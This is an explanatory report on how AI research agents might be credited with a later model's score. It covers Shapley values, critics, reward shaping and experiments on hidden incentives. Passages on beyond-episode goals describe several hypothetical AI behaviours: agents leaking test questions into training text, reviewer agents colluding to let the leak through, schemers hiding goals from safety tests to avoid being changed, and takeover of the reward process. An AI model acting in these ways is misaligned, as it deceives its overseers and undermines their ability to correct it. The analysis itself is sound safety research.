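The computation required also grows very fast. Three contributions have eight possible combinations, while 400 have 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes the usual shortcut, which is to sample random orders and stop adding data once further additions make almost no difference. Even so, a single complete order of 400 contributions takes 400 training runs.

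*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) avoids retraining by crediting each training example for its effect at each update of a single run. This is also more relevant to a company, which wants to know an example's value to the model it built, while retraining on many subsets measures the example's average value across many models. But the method covers training examples, so it has no obvious way to value a change to the optimizer. It is also hard to apply to a data filter, because the pages the filter removed were never used in the run.

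*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the Shapley value to one agent's actions over time to separate skill from luck. In its example, an agent's first action leads either to a branch where its last action determines the reward or to one where a coin flip does. An agent that wins the coin flip should get no credit for its last action, but most of the existing methods tested in the paper gave it some. Similarly, a research system should get no credit for a useless filter that happened to be in a successful run. The paper's method identifies luck by replaying the sequence with some actions changed. This takes little compute in the paper's small test environments, but here it would mean retraining a successor.

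### Predicting the result

A critic, introduced earlier as a second model that predicts the return, could make much of this retraining unnecessary. Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Investigate Next*, a paper from Meta published in October, trained one for AI research agents. At each decision point, a language model reads a summary of the evidence so far and either writes instructions for the next investigation or stops. A separate agent then carries out the investigation, which may involve many steps. The critic makes one prediction per decision:

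V(oₜ) = E[Gₜ | oₜ]

Here oₜ is the summary and Gₜ is the undiscounted return over the rest of the episode. The researchers trained the critic on the actual returns of completed research episodes. Changes in its prediction then give credit well before the project ends. If the critic estimates a 30% chance of success before an investigation and 50% after it, the decision to run that investigation earns roughly +0.2. A failed experiment can earn credit this way if it rules out a bad idea.

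Predicting returns once per decision gave a lower typical error than predicting them at every piece of text. The difference on new episodes was 0.11, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 1. Experience from other kinds of research also reduced error. After five episodes in a new environment, a critic with that experience had an error 0.053 lower than one without it.

Training had uneven effects on the agents. Samanta and colleagues trained one policy on three environments (finding formulas, finding physical laws and improving small neural networks). It solved 63 formula tasks, up from 50 before training. It also solved 84 tasks in a fourth environment, where the agent works out which variables influence which, although the policy had not been trained there. The untrained agent solved 76. But when they trained the policy on the fourth environment alone, it solved only 48 tasks there.

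A critic for successors would need completed episodes that each end in a successor's score. Samanta and colleagues used 50 episodes per environment to compare critics, and a company that finishes nine models a year would need more than five years to collect that many. The company could train the critic mostly on small, fast research tasks, but the critic would then assign credit largely according to what works in those tasks.

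### Paying the reward earlier

Other methods split the late reward across an episode's actions. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) addresses the slow learning caused by long delays. Methods that pass value estimates back one step at a time need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. RUDDER trains a model to predict an episode's total return from the sequence of situations and actions, then rewards each action with the change in the prediction.

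Suppose the predictor first predicts a gain of 0.5 points. The prediction rises to 0.9 when a research system adds the filter, stays at 0.9 when it renames a variable, and falls to 0.2 when it introduces a bug. The three actions receive rewards of +0.4, 0 and −0.7, which add up to −0.3, the last prediction minus the first. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this reward redistribution. They prove that it leaves the best policy unchanged even if the predictions are poor, as long as the rewards add up to the original return. Good predictions make learning much faster. But the predictor learns from completed episodes, so, like a critic, it has too few successors to learn from.

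Potential-based shaping adds temporary rewards for intermediate progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that developers can add rewards of the following form without changing which policy is best:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ (phi), the potential, is the developers' estimate of how promising a situation is. The agent takes action a in situation s and ends up in situation s′. Over a whole episode, nearly all of the added rewards cancel:

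F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

T is the last step. If the potential is 0 in the final situation, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent does. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other added reward has this property in general.

For a data filter, Φ could start at 0 and rise to 0.4 when the filter passes a small test. With γ at 1, the research system receives a reward of 0.4 immediately. When the successor's score arrives, Φ returns to 0 and the training process subtracts the 0.4. The system's total reward is then 0 if the filter did nothing for the successor, or 0.1 if it added 0.1 points. The early reward speeds up learning but doesn't change the total, which depends only on the successor's score.

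The cancellation requires the episode to run until the score arrives. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the potential must be 0 at the end of an episode even if the developers cut the episode off. If a company ended the episode at the small test and let the author keep the 0.4, the best policy would be to pass small tests. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately gives up the guarantee in this way to make learning faster. The original guarantee also assumes a fixed potential, but the estimates that guide modern systems keep changing during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

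Because neither method changes which policy is best, neither removes the long-range incentive. If a filter that leaks test questions into the training text would raise the successor's score, it remains a good choice under both methods. Even a low discount factor would not change this, because with an ideal redistribution, the expected immediate reward for an action already includes its effect on the distant result. Similarly, Müller and Kudenko show that if Φ is the true long-run value of each situation, the best action earns a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every worse action earns less. An agent trained on these rewards with a discount factor γ of 0 would consider only the next reward but still choose the action with the best effect months later.

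### When the author is no longer in use

Suppose the company solves all of this and learns that the filter was worth 0.3 points. The research system that wrote it is three months old, and the company now uses a newer one. The policy-gradient rule assumes that the system in training chose the actions itself. The standard correction multiplies the reward by an importance ratio:

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

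The ratio compares how likely the new and old systems are to take the same action. If the new system is half as likely to write the filter, the filter counts half as much. This breaks down for long pieces of work, because the ratios for individual words multiply. If the new system gives each of 1,000 words 1% less probability than the old one did, the combined ratio is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Most old work then counts for almost nothing, while a few pieces can count far too much. The company must also have stored the old probabilities.

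Samanta and colleagues face a mild form of the problem because their model can change several times during one research episode. They compute the ratio separately for each small piece of text and drop any piece whose ratio falls outside a set range, though a penalty still discourages the new model from drifting away from the old one. This keeps training stable, but the reward then mainly reinforces what both versions would have done. They have not tested investigations that last hours or days, and they warn that outdated data may become a much bigger problem there. SEAL could avoid outdated data only because its scores arrive within a minute.

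A company could also fine-tune the new system on records of contributions that did well, without any ratios. That would treat lucky contributions as good ones and teach the system to propose a filter that is already in the recipe, where proposing it again adds nothing. A recurring kind of choice, such as testing a filter on several languages before submitting it, can still usefully carry over.

### How strong the signal could be

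In the toy case, one contribution accounts for about 0.2% of the variance in a successor's score (0.0025 out of 1.25). After ten successors, which take more than a year of frontier training, the estimated effect of a choice worth 0.05 points has a standard error of 0.71, so it would have the right sign about 53% of the time. The number of successors needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. The table gives this number for a standard error of half the effect.

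| True value of the choice | Successors with one shared score | Time at nine a year | Controlled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 8,000 | About 890 years | 1,600 |
| 0.2 points | 500 | About 56 years | 100 |
| 0.5 points | 80 | About 9 years | 16 |
| 1 point | 20 | About 2 years | 4 |

A company could therefore afford to test a few major contributions properly, with a handful of extra runs for each. Smaller contributions would have to be tested in small-scale runs, whose results may not carry over to a full-sized model.

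The shared score is more informative about habits that affect all of a research system's work. If more careful testing made each of the 400 contributions 0.005 points better, the successor would gain 2 points, and about five successors would be enough to notice. But this requires comparing successors built with the habit to otherwise similar ones built without it. In practice, each new model also gets more computing power and different human decisions, so a company would struggle to tell whether a gain came from a better research system or from these other changes.

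Real successors could also help check a critic. If the critic predicts each successor's total gain, and ε is the only other source of error, the average over nine scores has a standard error of 0.5/√9, or about 0.17 points. That is enough to notice within a year that the critic overestimates the total by a third of a point, but not to identify which of the 400 contributions it misjudged. The critic would still be assigning nearly all of the individual credit based on what it learned elsewhere.

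## Does a delayed reward favor goals that reach beyond the episode?

If a company rewards a coding session with the score of a successor model, training directly favors systems that act as though they care about that score, even though it arrives months after the session ends. Training does not directly favor caring about anything after that score. A system could still develop goals that extend beyond it, because a goal with no time limit can lead to the same rewarded actions as a goal that ends with the score.

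### Two meanings of an episode

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode" that people usually conflate. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that developers choose to reward at the end, such as a game of chess, a conversation with a user or a coding session. The incentivized episode is the period after an action in which its consequences can influence training updates. Training does not directly push a system to care about anything after that period. A goal concerned with those later consequences is a beyond-episode goal.

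His example is a training process that runs from January 1 to July 1, 2023. No update can depend on something that happened more than six months after the action, so the incentivized episode lasts at most six months. It can be far shorter. If users rate each conversation as soon as it ends and those ratings are the only reward, the incentivized episode may be a single conversation.

Developers can also underestimate how long an episode is. A language model predicts text one small piece at a time, and a developer might count each prediction as an episode. But the network can reuse its internal calculations in later predictions, so, as Carlsmith understands it, training also rewards calculations that help only later in the text.

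He then considers an agent that chooses once a day between taking 1 point of reward for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode. If yesterday's agent gave, today's agent gets 10 points for giving and 11 for taking. If yesterday's agent took, today's agent gets 0 for giving and 1 for taking. Taking earns one more point either way. So when each choice gets credit only for its own day's reward, the policy-gradient rule strengthens taking, even though always giving would earn 10 points a day and always taking would earn 1.

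Carlsmith was unsure whether this still holds when the agent cannot tell what happened yesterday, since a surprisingly good day might then reinforce giving. It does hold on average if the agent's choice today does not depend on its choice yesterday. Yesterday's gift adds the same 10 points to both of today's options, and adding a constant to every return leaves the expected update unchanged, just as subtracting the baseline b does. Other algorithms can behave differently. Krueger and colleagues found in 2020 that Q-learning, for example, sometimes learned to give.

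A research session involves a similar choice between passing its own tests and improving a later model. A company that rewards only the tests trains its research systems to neglect the later model whenever the two goals conflict.

### How far the successor's score reaches

Suppose a research system writes a data filter on day 0. The company scores the successor on day 90, works out what the filter added, and only then updates the research system's parameters. The return for the session is:

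G = r + wS

Here r is the reward from the session's own tests, S is what the filter added to the successor's score, and w is the weight on S. Anything the filter causes before day 90 can affect the update if it changes S, but events from day 91 on can't, because the company has already made the update. The delayed reward therefore extends the incentivized episode from one session to 90 days.

Even within the 90 days, only consequences that affect the score influence training. If the filter also makes the successor's answers easier to read but the score doesn't measure readability, training does not favor caring about readable answers.

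Three actions with invented values show where the incentive stops.

| Action | Adds to the session's reward | Adds to the successor's score | Adds to the score of the model after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Action A might be a quick change that passes every test but does nothing for the successor, and B a more careful version that takes longer. A has a return of 1.0 and B has a return of 0.6 + 0.8w, where w is the weight on the later score, so B has the higher return once w exceeds 0.5. If the later score counts fully (w = 1), the returns are 1.0 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. C has the largest total benefit, but most of it arrives after the update. A system that chose C out of concern for the long run would get a return 1.0 lower than if it chose B, and training would make that choice less likely.

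Developers can also end up with a much smaller weight than they intended. With the per-action discount factor of 0.9999 from the earlier example, w is practically zero. Training then favors A, and the incentivized episode is still effectively a few hours long.

The company could reward or select its research systems in several other ways. The table compares five arrangements. Later scores count fully unless the table gives a discount.

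| Arrangement | Which results reach the update | How far ahead training favors caring | Favored action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the end of the session | The session's tests | Hours | A |
| Stored sessions, reinforced when the successor has a score | The tests and the successor's score | To the date of the score | B |
| A value function that chains generations, with γ = 0.9 | The tests, the successor's score and an estimate of all later scores | No fixed end, with half the weight within about seven generations | C, if the estimate is accurate |
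| A judge who predicts the result | The judge's forecast | As far as the judge looks ahead | Whichever the judge rates highest |
| Developers keep the models whose successors do well | None, since the developers choose between whole models | To the date of the choice, but weakly | B, against pressure toward A from session rewards |

### Chaining one generation to the next

A successor may itself do research, so a company might also want to reward a session for its effect on the successor's successors. The standard way to do this in reinforcement learning is to define the value of each generation in terms of the next:

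V_k = r_k + γV_{k+1}

V_k is the value of everything from generation k onward, r_k is the reward from generation k alone, and γ now discounts each generation instead of each action. Substituting the same formula for V_{k+1}, and repeating, gives:

V_k = r_k + γr_{k+1} + γ²r_{k+2} + …

At γ = 0.9, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10. The first n generations account for 1 − 0.9ⁿ of that total, which is 52% for seven generations and 90% for 22. At nine models a year, seven generations take about nine months and 22 take nearly two and a half years. If a new model appears only every six months, seven generations take three and a half years and 22 take 11 years.

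Under this reward, A is still worth 1.0, while B is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.32. C is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 2.0 = 2.0, so training now favors it. With a single successor's score, consequences after a certain date don't affect the update. With chained values, the weight of later generations shrinks but never reaches zero. The developers are therefore training for an open-ended goal, because a system that cared about every future generation, with the same discount, would earn the most reward.

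The company must also decide whether r_k measures a model's performance or its gain over the previous model. Suppose B is a filter that stays in the recipe and adds 0.8 points to every later model. If r_k measures performance, the filter counts again in each generation, so B is worth 0.6 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.8 and beats A at any γ above one third. If r_k measures the gain, the filter counts once and B beats A only when γ exceeds 0.5.

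In practice the company can't wait for all the later scores. It would update the research system when the successor arrives and use a critic to estimate V_{k+1}, perhaps from how well the successor does research. The update for this session would then depend on the critic's forecast instead of the real scores of the third or seventh generation. If the forecast is accurate, training favors C as strongly as it would if the company had waited. But such a critic would have even less data to learn from than one that predicts a single successor's score, because it would have to wait seven generations to check a forecast that far ahead.

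### Rewarding a forecast

A judge can forecast a result without waiting for any successor. Carlsmith imagines a human overseer who sees a model act, predicts how many gold coins the action will eventually bring in, and rewards the model at once. If the predictions are perfect, the updates are the same as if the overseer had waited to count the coins. Carlsmith still excludes predicted consequences from the incentivized episode, which he defines by consequences that have already occurred and influenced the update. He warns that forecasts are therefore one way developers might train systems with long-range aims on short episodes.

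Developers may find this attractive because training on real long-term results takes too long. Carlsmith notes that a company that wants a model to increase profits over the next year cannot run many year-long episodes. It can instead reward short-term behavior that seems likely to increase profits. The model might then learn to aim at the company's assessments. But if the assessor judges well and is hard to manipulate, a model that aims at long-term profit could do just as well or better. Approval rewards rely on the same kind of judgment.

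A reward based on a forecast also distinguishes less well between models' goals than one based on a measured result. In Carlsmith's example, an assessor can tell that a model's behavior will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also harm outsiders. The assessor then gives the same reward to a model that wants harmless success and to one that wants success at any cost. A reward based on the actual outcome after three years could differ between the two. Someone who rates data filters by their expected effect on the next model has the same problem if a filter's side effects appear only in the model after that.

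Forecasts are also the most disputed case for Carlsmith's definition. A commenter on his essay argues that nobody can know "by definition" what training pushes a model to care about. Developers could use tools that read a network's internal activity to look for signs that a model cares about the distant future, and reward those signs. This would deliberately train for long-term concern, yet under Carlsmith's definition it would not directly pressure the model toward it. The commenter instead proposes the term "incentivizing episode" for the span whose events cause the updates, though the updates may favor goals that reach well past it. In the commenter's view, what matters is how reliably good performance within the episode goes together with a longer-range goal.

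Carlsmith grants in his essay that a longer-term goal sometimes earns more reward than a short-term one, and that it is then more natural to say training pushes toward the longer-term goal. He still calls such goals beyond-episode and admits that a precise definition might be tricky.

The objection shows that a short incentivized episode does not guarantee short-range goals. Still, events on day 91 cannot change an update made on day 90. A company can confirm this by examining its training process, but it needs experiments to find out which goals the update produces.

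### Choosing between whole models

Selecting between whole models also creates incentives, even though it changes no parameters. Carlsmith describes a deliberately unrealistic case in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, a strategy video game. Ordinary training updates each agent after every game, and the developers then keep the agent that does best in the final game. An agent that could sacrifice early games to improve its last one would have an advantage, even though the updates penalize the sacrifice.

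The equivalent for research systems is to build several candidates, have each help train a successor, and keep the candidate whose successor scores highest. Among the three invented actions, B adds the most to the successor's score, so this selection favors systems that pick B, while rewards at the end of each session favor A. Repeating the selection over many generations would extend its reach to later successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine already does something similar with coding agents, choosing which agent to modify next partly by how each agent's descendants performed.

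Carlsmith expects such outer loops to be much weaker than training updates in many cases. Choosing one of eight candidates provides at most three bits of information, and a company that finishes nine models a year could do it only a few times. Session rewards can change the parameters thousands of times between choices. Researchers also select more loosely, by trying different training methods and keeping the ones that work. Carlsmith considers this selection weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely scheming is.

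### Different motives for the same choice

A research system that reliably picks B may have no goal that involves the successor. It may have learned research habits, such as testing a filter on several languages before submitting it, because sessions with those habits earned more reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known case of this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

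Alternatively, the system may want only for the successor to score well, a goal that ends with the measured result, and choose whatever it expects to raise the score. Or it may have a goal without an end date, such as making AI systems more capable indefinitely or gaining power for itself. It would then pick B because B also helps with that goal, or because high reward now keeps the developers from changing it.

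Training cannot separate these motives while they all lead to B. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, they lead to different behavior in situations that training did not cover. Collections of habits are unlikely to turn into competent new strategies, while a capable system that wants reward will look for new ways to get it. The essay notes that its analysis leaves out the effect of a system's reflection on its own motives, which might matter more than training.

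Developers could try to tell these motives apart by announcing that nobody would score the successor. A system with a goal bounded by the score would then no longer have a reason to prefer B over A. A system acting on habit would probably still choose B, and so might one that wants AI to improve indefinitely. If developers then offered C, only a system with a goal that reaches past the successor would have a clear reason to take it. The test works less well on a system that recognizes it as a test, since a schemer could choose B to hide its goal.

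### How a bounded reward could produce an unbounded goal

Carlsmith suggests that goals do not have time limits by default. If developers give a model five minutes to solve a math problem, it may learn to want the problem solved, and it may still want this after the five minutes are over. Similarly, "make good models" is a natural goal for a research system to learn. The goal "make the next model look good until the company records its score" includes an extra condition, which training does little to favor as long as good models also score well.

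However, simplicity does not clearly favor scheming over other motives. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that training may favor a single goal that applies in every situation over a patchwork of habits. But performing well is always the best strategy in training, so a schemer's extra reasoning never changes its behavior there. That reasoning may therefore disappear, leaving a system that simply wants to perform well.

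Carlsmith points out that a model may measure time in words processed or steps taken, which need not match the calendar time its developers use. Waiting for the successor's score makes the mismatch extreme, because a session that the company stores and trains on 90 days later contains no trace of the wait. The system might learn that results beyond the session matter without learning that they stop mattering on a particular date. Carlsmith thinks that uncertainty about how models represent time makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely.

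There are also reasons to expect training to remove such goals. A model that spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the math problem within a century would get no reward, and training would discourage it from repeating this. Before a system understands how its developers are training it, they can offer it chances to give up reward now for more later, and penalize it for accepting. A system that already understands its training might decline and keep its long-term goal.

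With real successors, the penalty for looking too far ahead would be very weak. In the earlier toy calculation, ten successors barely showed whether a choice worth 0.05 points helped or hurt. If a research system's pursuit of an open-ended goal lowers its successor's score by 0.05 points, an update based on those scores would discourage the goal only slightly more often than it encouraged it. Carlsmith calls this looseness slack, and it lets goals survive even though they do not earn the most reward.

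The same weakness limits how strongly successors' scores could create a goal. Most of a research system's motives would probably come from pretraining and from faster rewards, such as passing tests. A critic or judge can provide far more feedback than a few successors can, so it could shape the system much more, but any mistakes it made about the long run would become part of the training signal. Developers could also run small experiments with models that take hours to train, and include options like C so that they can penalize systems that choose them. These experiments would provide much more feedback about time limits than real successors would, but what a system learns from them might not carry over to full-sized models.

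Carlsmith also considers whether training could make a system's goal longer-term because that improves its performance in training. A system with a flawed short-term goal would lose reward, whereas one with a long-term goal might perform well to avoid being changed. But training updates parameters in tiny steps, so nearly every step toward the long-term goal would have to raise the reward. He compares this with a man who mainly wants time with his family in the near future. A tiny change to the connections in his brain would not make him care about the distant future instead. Carlsmith does not rule the process out, because networks have so many parameters that an unexpected path might exist.

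### When the episode lasts for months

Carlsmith argues that training with month-long episodes does not reward caring about distant galaxies trillions of years from now, because no update can depend on them, and a system that sacrificed reward within the month for those galaxies would be penalized. He still thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals at least somewhat more likely. A system trained this way would get used to reasoning about later consequences and become better at predicting them, so it would already have much of what a long-term goal requires. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition that a system trained to care about a month is more likely to end up caring about the whole future than one trained to care about five minutes. He cannot justify this intuition, and he doubts that an appeal to simplicity would justify it, since five minutes is not obviously a simpler limit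 than a month.

Longer episodes also make a system more dangerous when it wants only its reward for the current episode. Such a system has a reason to help seize control of the reward process if doing so would increase its reward before the episode ends. It has a few hours to do this in a coding session, but months if its reward is the successor's score. Redwood Research likewise argues that a takeover becomes a more plausible way to get reward if a system treats its whole deployment as one long episode.

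The successor's score can also widen an episode to include many agents. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, and those actions may come from separate sessions. If one successor's score rewards every session that contributed to the model, thousands of agents are working within the same episode. Suppose one agent writes a filter that leaks test questions into the training text, and another reviews it. If the reviewer's reward depends on whether it finds faults, it gains by reporting the leak. If its reward is the successor's score, it gains by letting the leak through, even if it cares only about its own episode. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution would weaken this incentive, but the company would first have to work out what each agent contributed.

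A system might also think of itself as more than one session. Text about AI usually refers to a model by a single name, and developers may train a model to have a consistent character in every conversation. If a research system then comes to want reward, it may want reward for every copy of itself, or for every model with the same name. In that case it might count a successor's future rewards as its own, and its goals would extend past the date of the score. A system with a narrower sense of self would care about the successor only because of the score.

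One AI safety researcher has given tentative estimates of whether near-future models that seek reward will want it beyond the current episode. He gives 55% to models that want reward only for the current episode, 20% to models that want it across episodes but do nothing to protect that goal from training, and 25% to models that do protect it, by hiding it when necessary. These figures apply only to models that want reward for its own sake, not to systems that act on habit or have other goals.

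The 55% rests largely on his expectation that training episodes will affect each other. If agents work on the same code and each earns reward for its own part, an agent that neglects its part to help another loses reward, and training weakens its concern for the other agent. He also expects near-future models to be bad at hiding their goals from training and to have an easily altered sense of self. The 20% depends on training that keeps episodes separate, so that concern for other episodes doesn't reduce a model's reward. The 25% reflects selection through safety testing. A model with the goal of staying in use has a reason to pass its developers' safety tests, while a model concerned only with its current episode does not, so testing could favor the model that hides its goal.

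The 55% would be less reassuring under successor scoring. A model that cares only about its current episode is easier to control when the episode is a single session, because it has little time to act and little reason to cooperate with other sessions. If the reward is a shared score 90 days away, the same model has three months to act and a reason to cooperate with every agent working toward that score.

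Motives may also change after training. Redwood Research expects long-term goals to prevail over short-term ones when a system reflects on what it wants, because wanting reward right now gives the system little reason to preserve that desire. It says in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* that such changes could spread between agents through shared context and unauthorized copies running inside a company. So far this is an argument about what might happen. Such spread would matter particularly for research systems, because months-long projects need notes and shared memory, and an agent's notes can influence agents that start work long after its session ends.

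## What have experiments shown about rewards that cross episodes?

The case that delayed rewards produce long-range goals rests mostly on argument. Experiments have tested the narrower question of whether a learner acts for the sake of later results and which features of its training make it do so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners that can raise their scores in two ways. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can learn to predict better or drive away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

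Developers usually don't want a learner to use the second way. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it however long it trained, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it more often than chance. They asked whether changing the training method without changing the reward could reveal a hidden incentive.

### A game against one's past self

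The main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the one before.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, while always defecting earns −1/2. If the next step's reward is weighted by γ, cooperating is worth γ − 1/2 more than defecting, so it is the better choice when γ is above 0.5. Carlsmith's agent faces the same conflict between immediate and later reward, since it can take a point for itself or give ten to the next day's agent.

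Krueger and colleagues trained a learner whose single adjustable parameter sets its probability of defecting. It cannot see its previous move. They used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with the discount factor γ set to 0. A myopic learner should defect here, and this one nearly always did.

They then added an outer loop of population-based training, with each learner in its own copy of the game. After every T steps, the outer loop compared the learners' rewards on the last step, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusted their learning rates. The game's rewards and each learner's γ of 0 did not change, but the learners often cooperated when the population was large and the intervals were short.

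The reward table shows why. A learner that cooperates with a fixed probability p has an expected reward of:

p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

The first term is the reward gained from the learner's previous move, and the second is the reward lost from its current one. An update with γ at 0 treats the previous move as fixed, so it reflects only the loss and lowers p. The outer loop compares whole learners, and those with a higher p usually score better because they usually cooperated on the previous move too.

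Shorter intervals help cooperation because the outer loop acts more often, leaving ordinary updates less time to push learners back toward defecting. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that cooperation emerged only when the population was large enough and the interval short enough.

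The result also appeared in a second test, which used a prediction task instead of a game. A predictor guesses two random numbers that each average 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But if its guess for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Ordinary training led to guesses of 0, whereas population-based training often produced predictors that made larger errors now in exchange for smaller ones later.

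### Two ways to reveal the incentive

The outer loop revealed the incentive even with an interval of one step, when its horizon is no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues therefore suspected two separate causes and ran a control experiment for each.

The learners may cooperate because the outer loop optimizes over a longer period. Researchers tested this by replacing population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximizes the total reward over the last T steps. The learners cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

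The other is a correlation between a learner's current policy and its situation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards even when it doesn't cause them. To isolate this effect, they used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, with γ at 0 and no outer loop. Their learner averages the rewards that followed each action and picks the action with the higher average, except for occasional random choices.

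If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But the learner usually repeats its previous move, so it mostly receives 0 when it cooperates and −1/2 when it defects. The average rewards for the two moves can then stay close together, and the learner may keep cooperating. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

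This control result is fragile. Of the 30 runs, 10 learned to cooperate most of the time. All 30 began with an artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −1/2 and with a starting state in which the learner had just cooperated. Without such a start, the learner always defected. Some of the cooperating runs kept cooperating when the researchers extended them from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The control shows that setting γ to 0 does not guarantee myopic behavior under every algorithm, but it does not establish how often that setting fails to produce it.

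### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. The learners rotate through the copies of the environment, so the benefit of a learner's cooperation goes to the next learner to arrive. Cooperating then lowers a learner's score relative to the others, so the outer loop stops favoring cooperation.

Context swapping brought the results of both tests nearly back to those of ordinary training, and it kept Q-learning from cooperating most of the time in any run. In the worst remaining case, a population of 10 learners with an interval of one step, cooperation reached up to 20%.

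The researchers then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a reader will click and chooses which type to show at the top. Seeing an article increases the reader's interest in that topic, and readers who like what they see come back more often. Both effects are built into the simulation, so some drift happens under any training method. The researchers tested whether population-based training would increase it.

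In 20 trials with 20 learners and an interval of 10 steps, population-based training reached high accuracy sooner than ordinary training, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. At the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less drift below it. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive. The results held only when the readers started out evenly mixed and the mix could change faster than individual interests.

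Context swapping failed here, as it slowed learning under ordinary training and had no significant effect on the drift under population-based training. This is probably because the copies of the site become different over time, so when a learner is moved to another copy, its old predictions no longer work for the readers there.

### From parallel learners to generations of models

The game's results support Carlsmith's point that selection between whole models can favor behavior that every training update penalizes. They also support his expectation that such selection is often weak, since cooperation emerged only with many learners and frequent rounds of selection. Frontier model generations fit those conditions poorly, but automated searches over small models or agent programs fit them better because they can produce dozens of candidates in a day or two.

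The correlation effect could matter with far fewer models. Suppose a company's research systems descend from one another and share most of their training. A system that leaves clear notes and clean code probably also inherited them, which makes its own sessions more successful. A training method that attributes that success to the system's own habits would reinforce leaving good notes, even though the reward covers only the current session. The policy-gradient rule avoids this mistake on average when the current choice doesn't depend on the previous one, but a research system that reads its predecessor's notes doesn't meet that condition.

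A company could copy context swapping by assigning each system to a project that a different system had worked on. But research projects diverge, as the simulated news sites did, so a system may do badly in an unfamiliar codebase for reasons unrelated to its incentives. If thousands of agents run on the same weights, swapping their projects only passes the benefit of earlier work to another copy of the same model.

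The game cannot be used to study goals, because its learner is one number and "cooperating with its future self" describes how often it picks one of two actions. A language model can represent a future model in words and plan for it, so it could respond to a long-range incentive in ways this learner cannot. It could also notice a selection policy and act on it before any selection has happened.

### Language models that earn credit across attempts

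Newer work gives language models credit across episodes on purpose. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a 4-billion-parameter model up to three attempts at each task, always from the same starting point. After a failed attempt the model writes a reflection, which becomes part of the input for the next attempt. With their default weight of 0.6 per attempt, an action in the first attempt receives:

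G = g₁ + 0.6 g₂ + 0.36 g₃

Here g₁ is the return from that action to the end of the first attempt, and g₂ and g₃ are the returns of the next two attempts. Training credits the reflection with the reward of the attempt that follows it.

The model's success rate was 11 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 14 points higher on Minesweeper and 19 points higher in a simulated online shop. Both methods used the same number of attempts for each update. In Minesweeper, the model also tried more varied sequences of moves, which would be expected if early attempts earn credit for information that helps later. However, the reflections changed along with the reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of carrying credit across attempts.

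Other designs reward different things. *MAGE* (2026) rewards each episode for its improvement over the previous one and adds the discounted results of later episodes. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) rewards the number of tasks an agent completes over a series of episodes. In all three designs, the incentivized episode is the entire series, even if a developer thinks of each attempt as an episode.

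### Changing only how much later steps count

In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) varied γ directly. Their agent has to identify one of four hidden targets. It can call tools that return noisy clues, but each call incurs a penalty, and it must eventually answer. All the probabilities are known, so the researchers can calculate the best action at every point and compare it with the agent's choice.

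The experiments compared two main kinds of reward. The outcome reward depends on whether the final answer is right and how much the tools cost. The one-step process reward scores each tool call by how much it immediately improves the agent's apparent progress, with the discount factor γ set to 0. This process reward undervalues a tool whose clue is useful only in combination with a later one.

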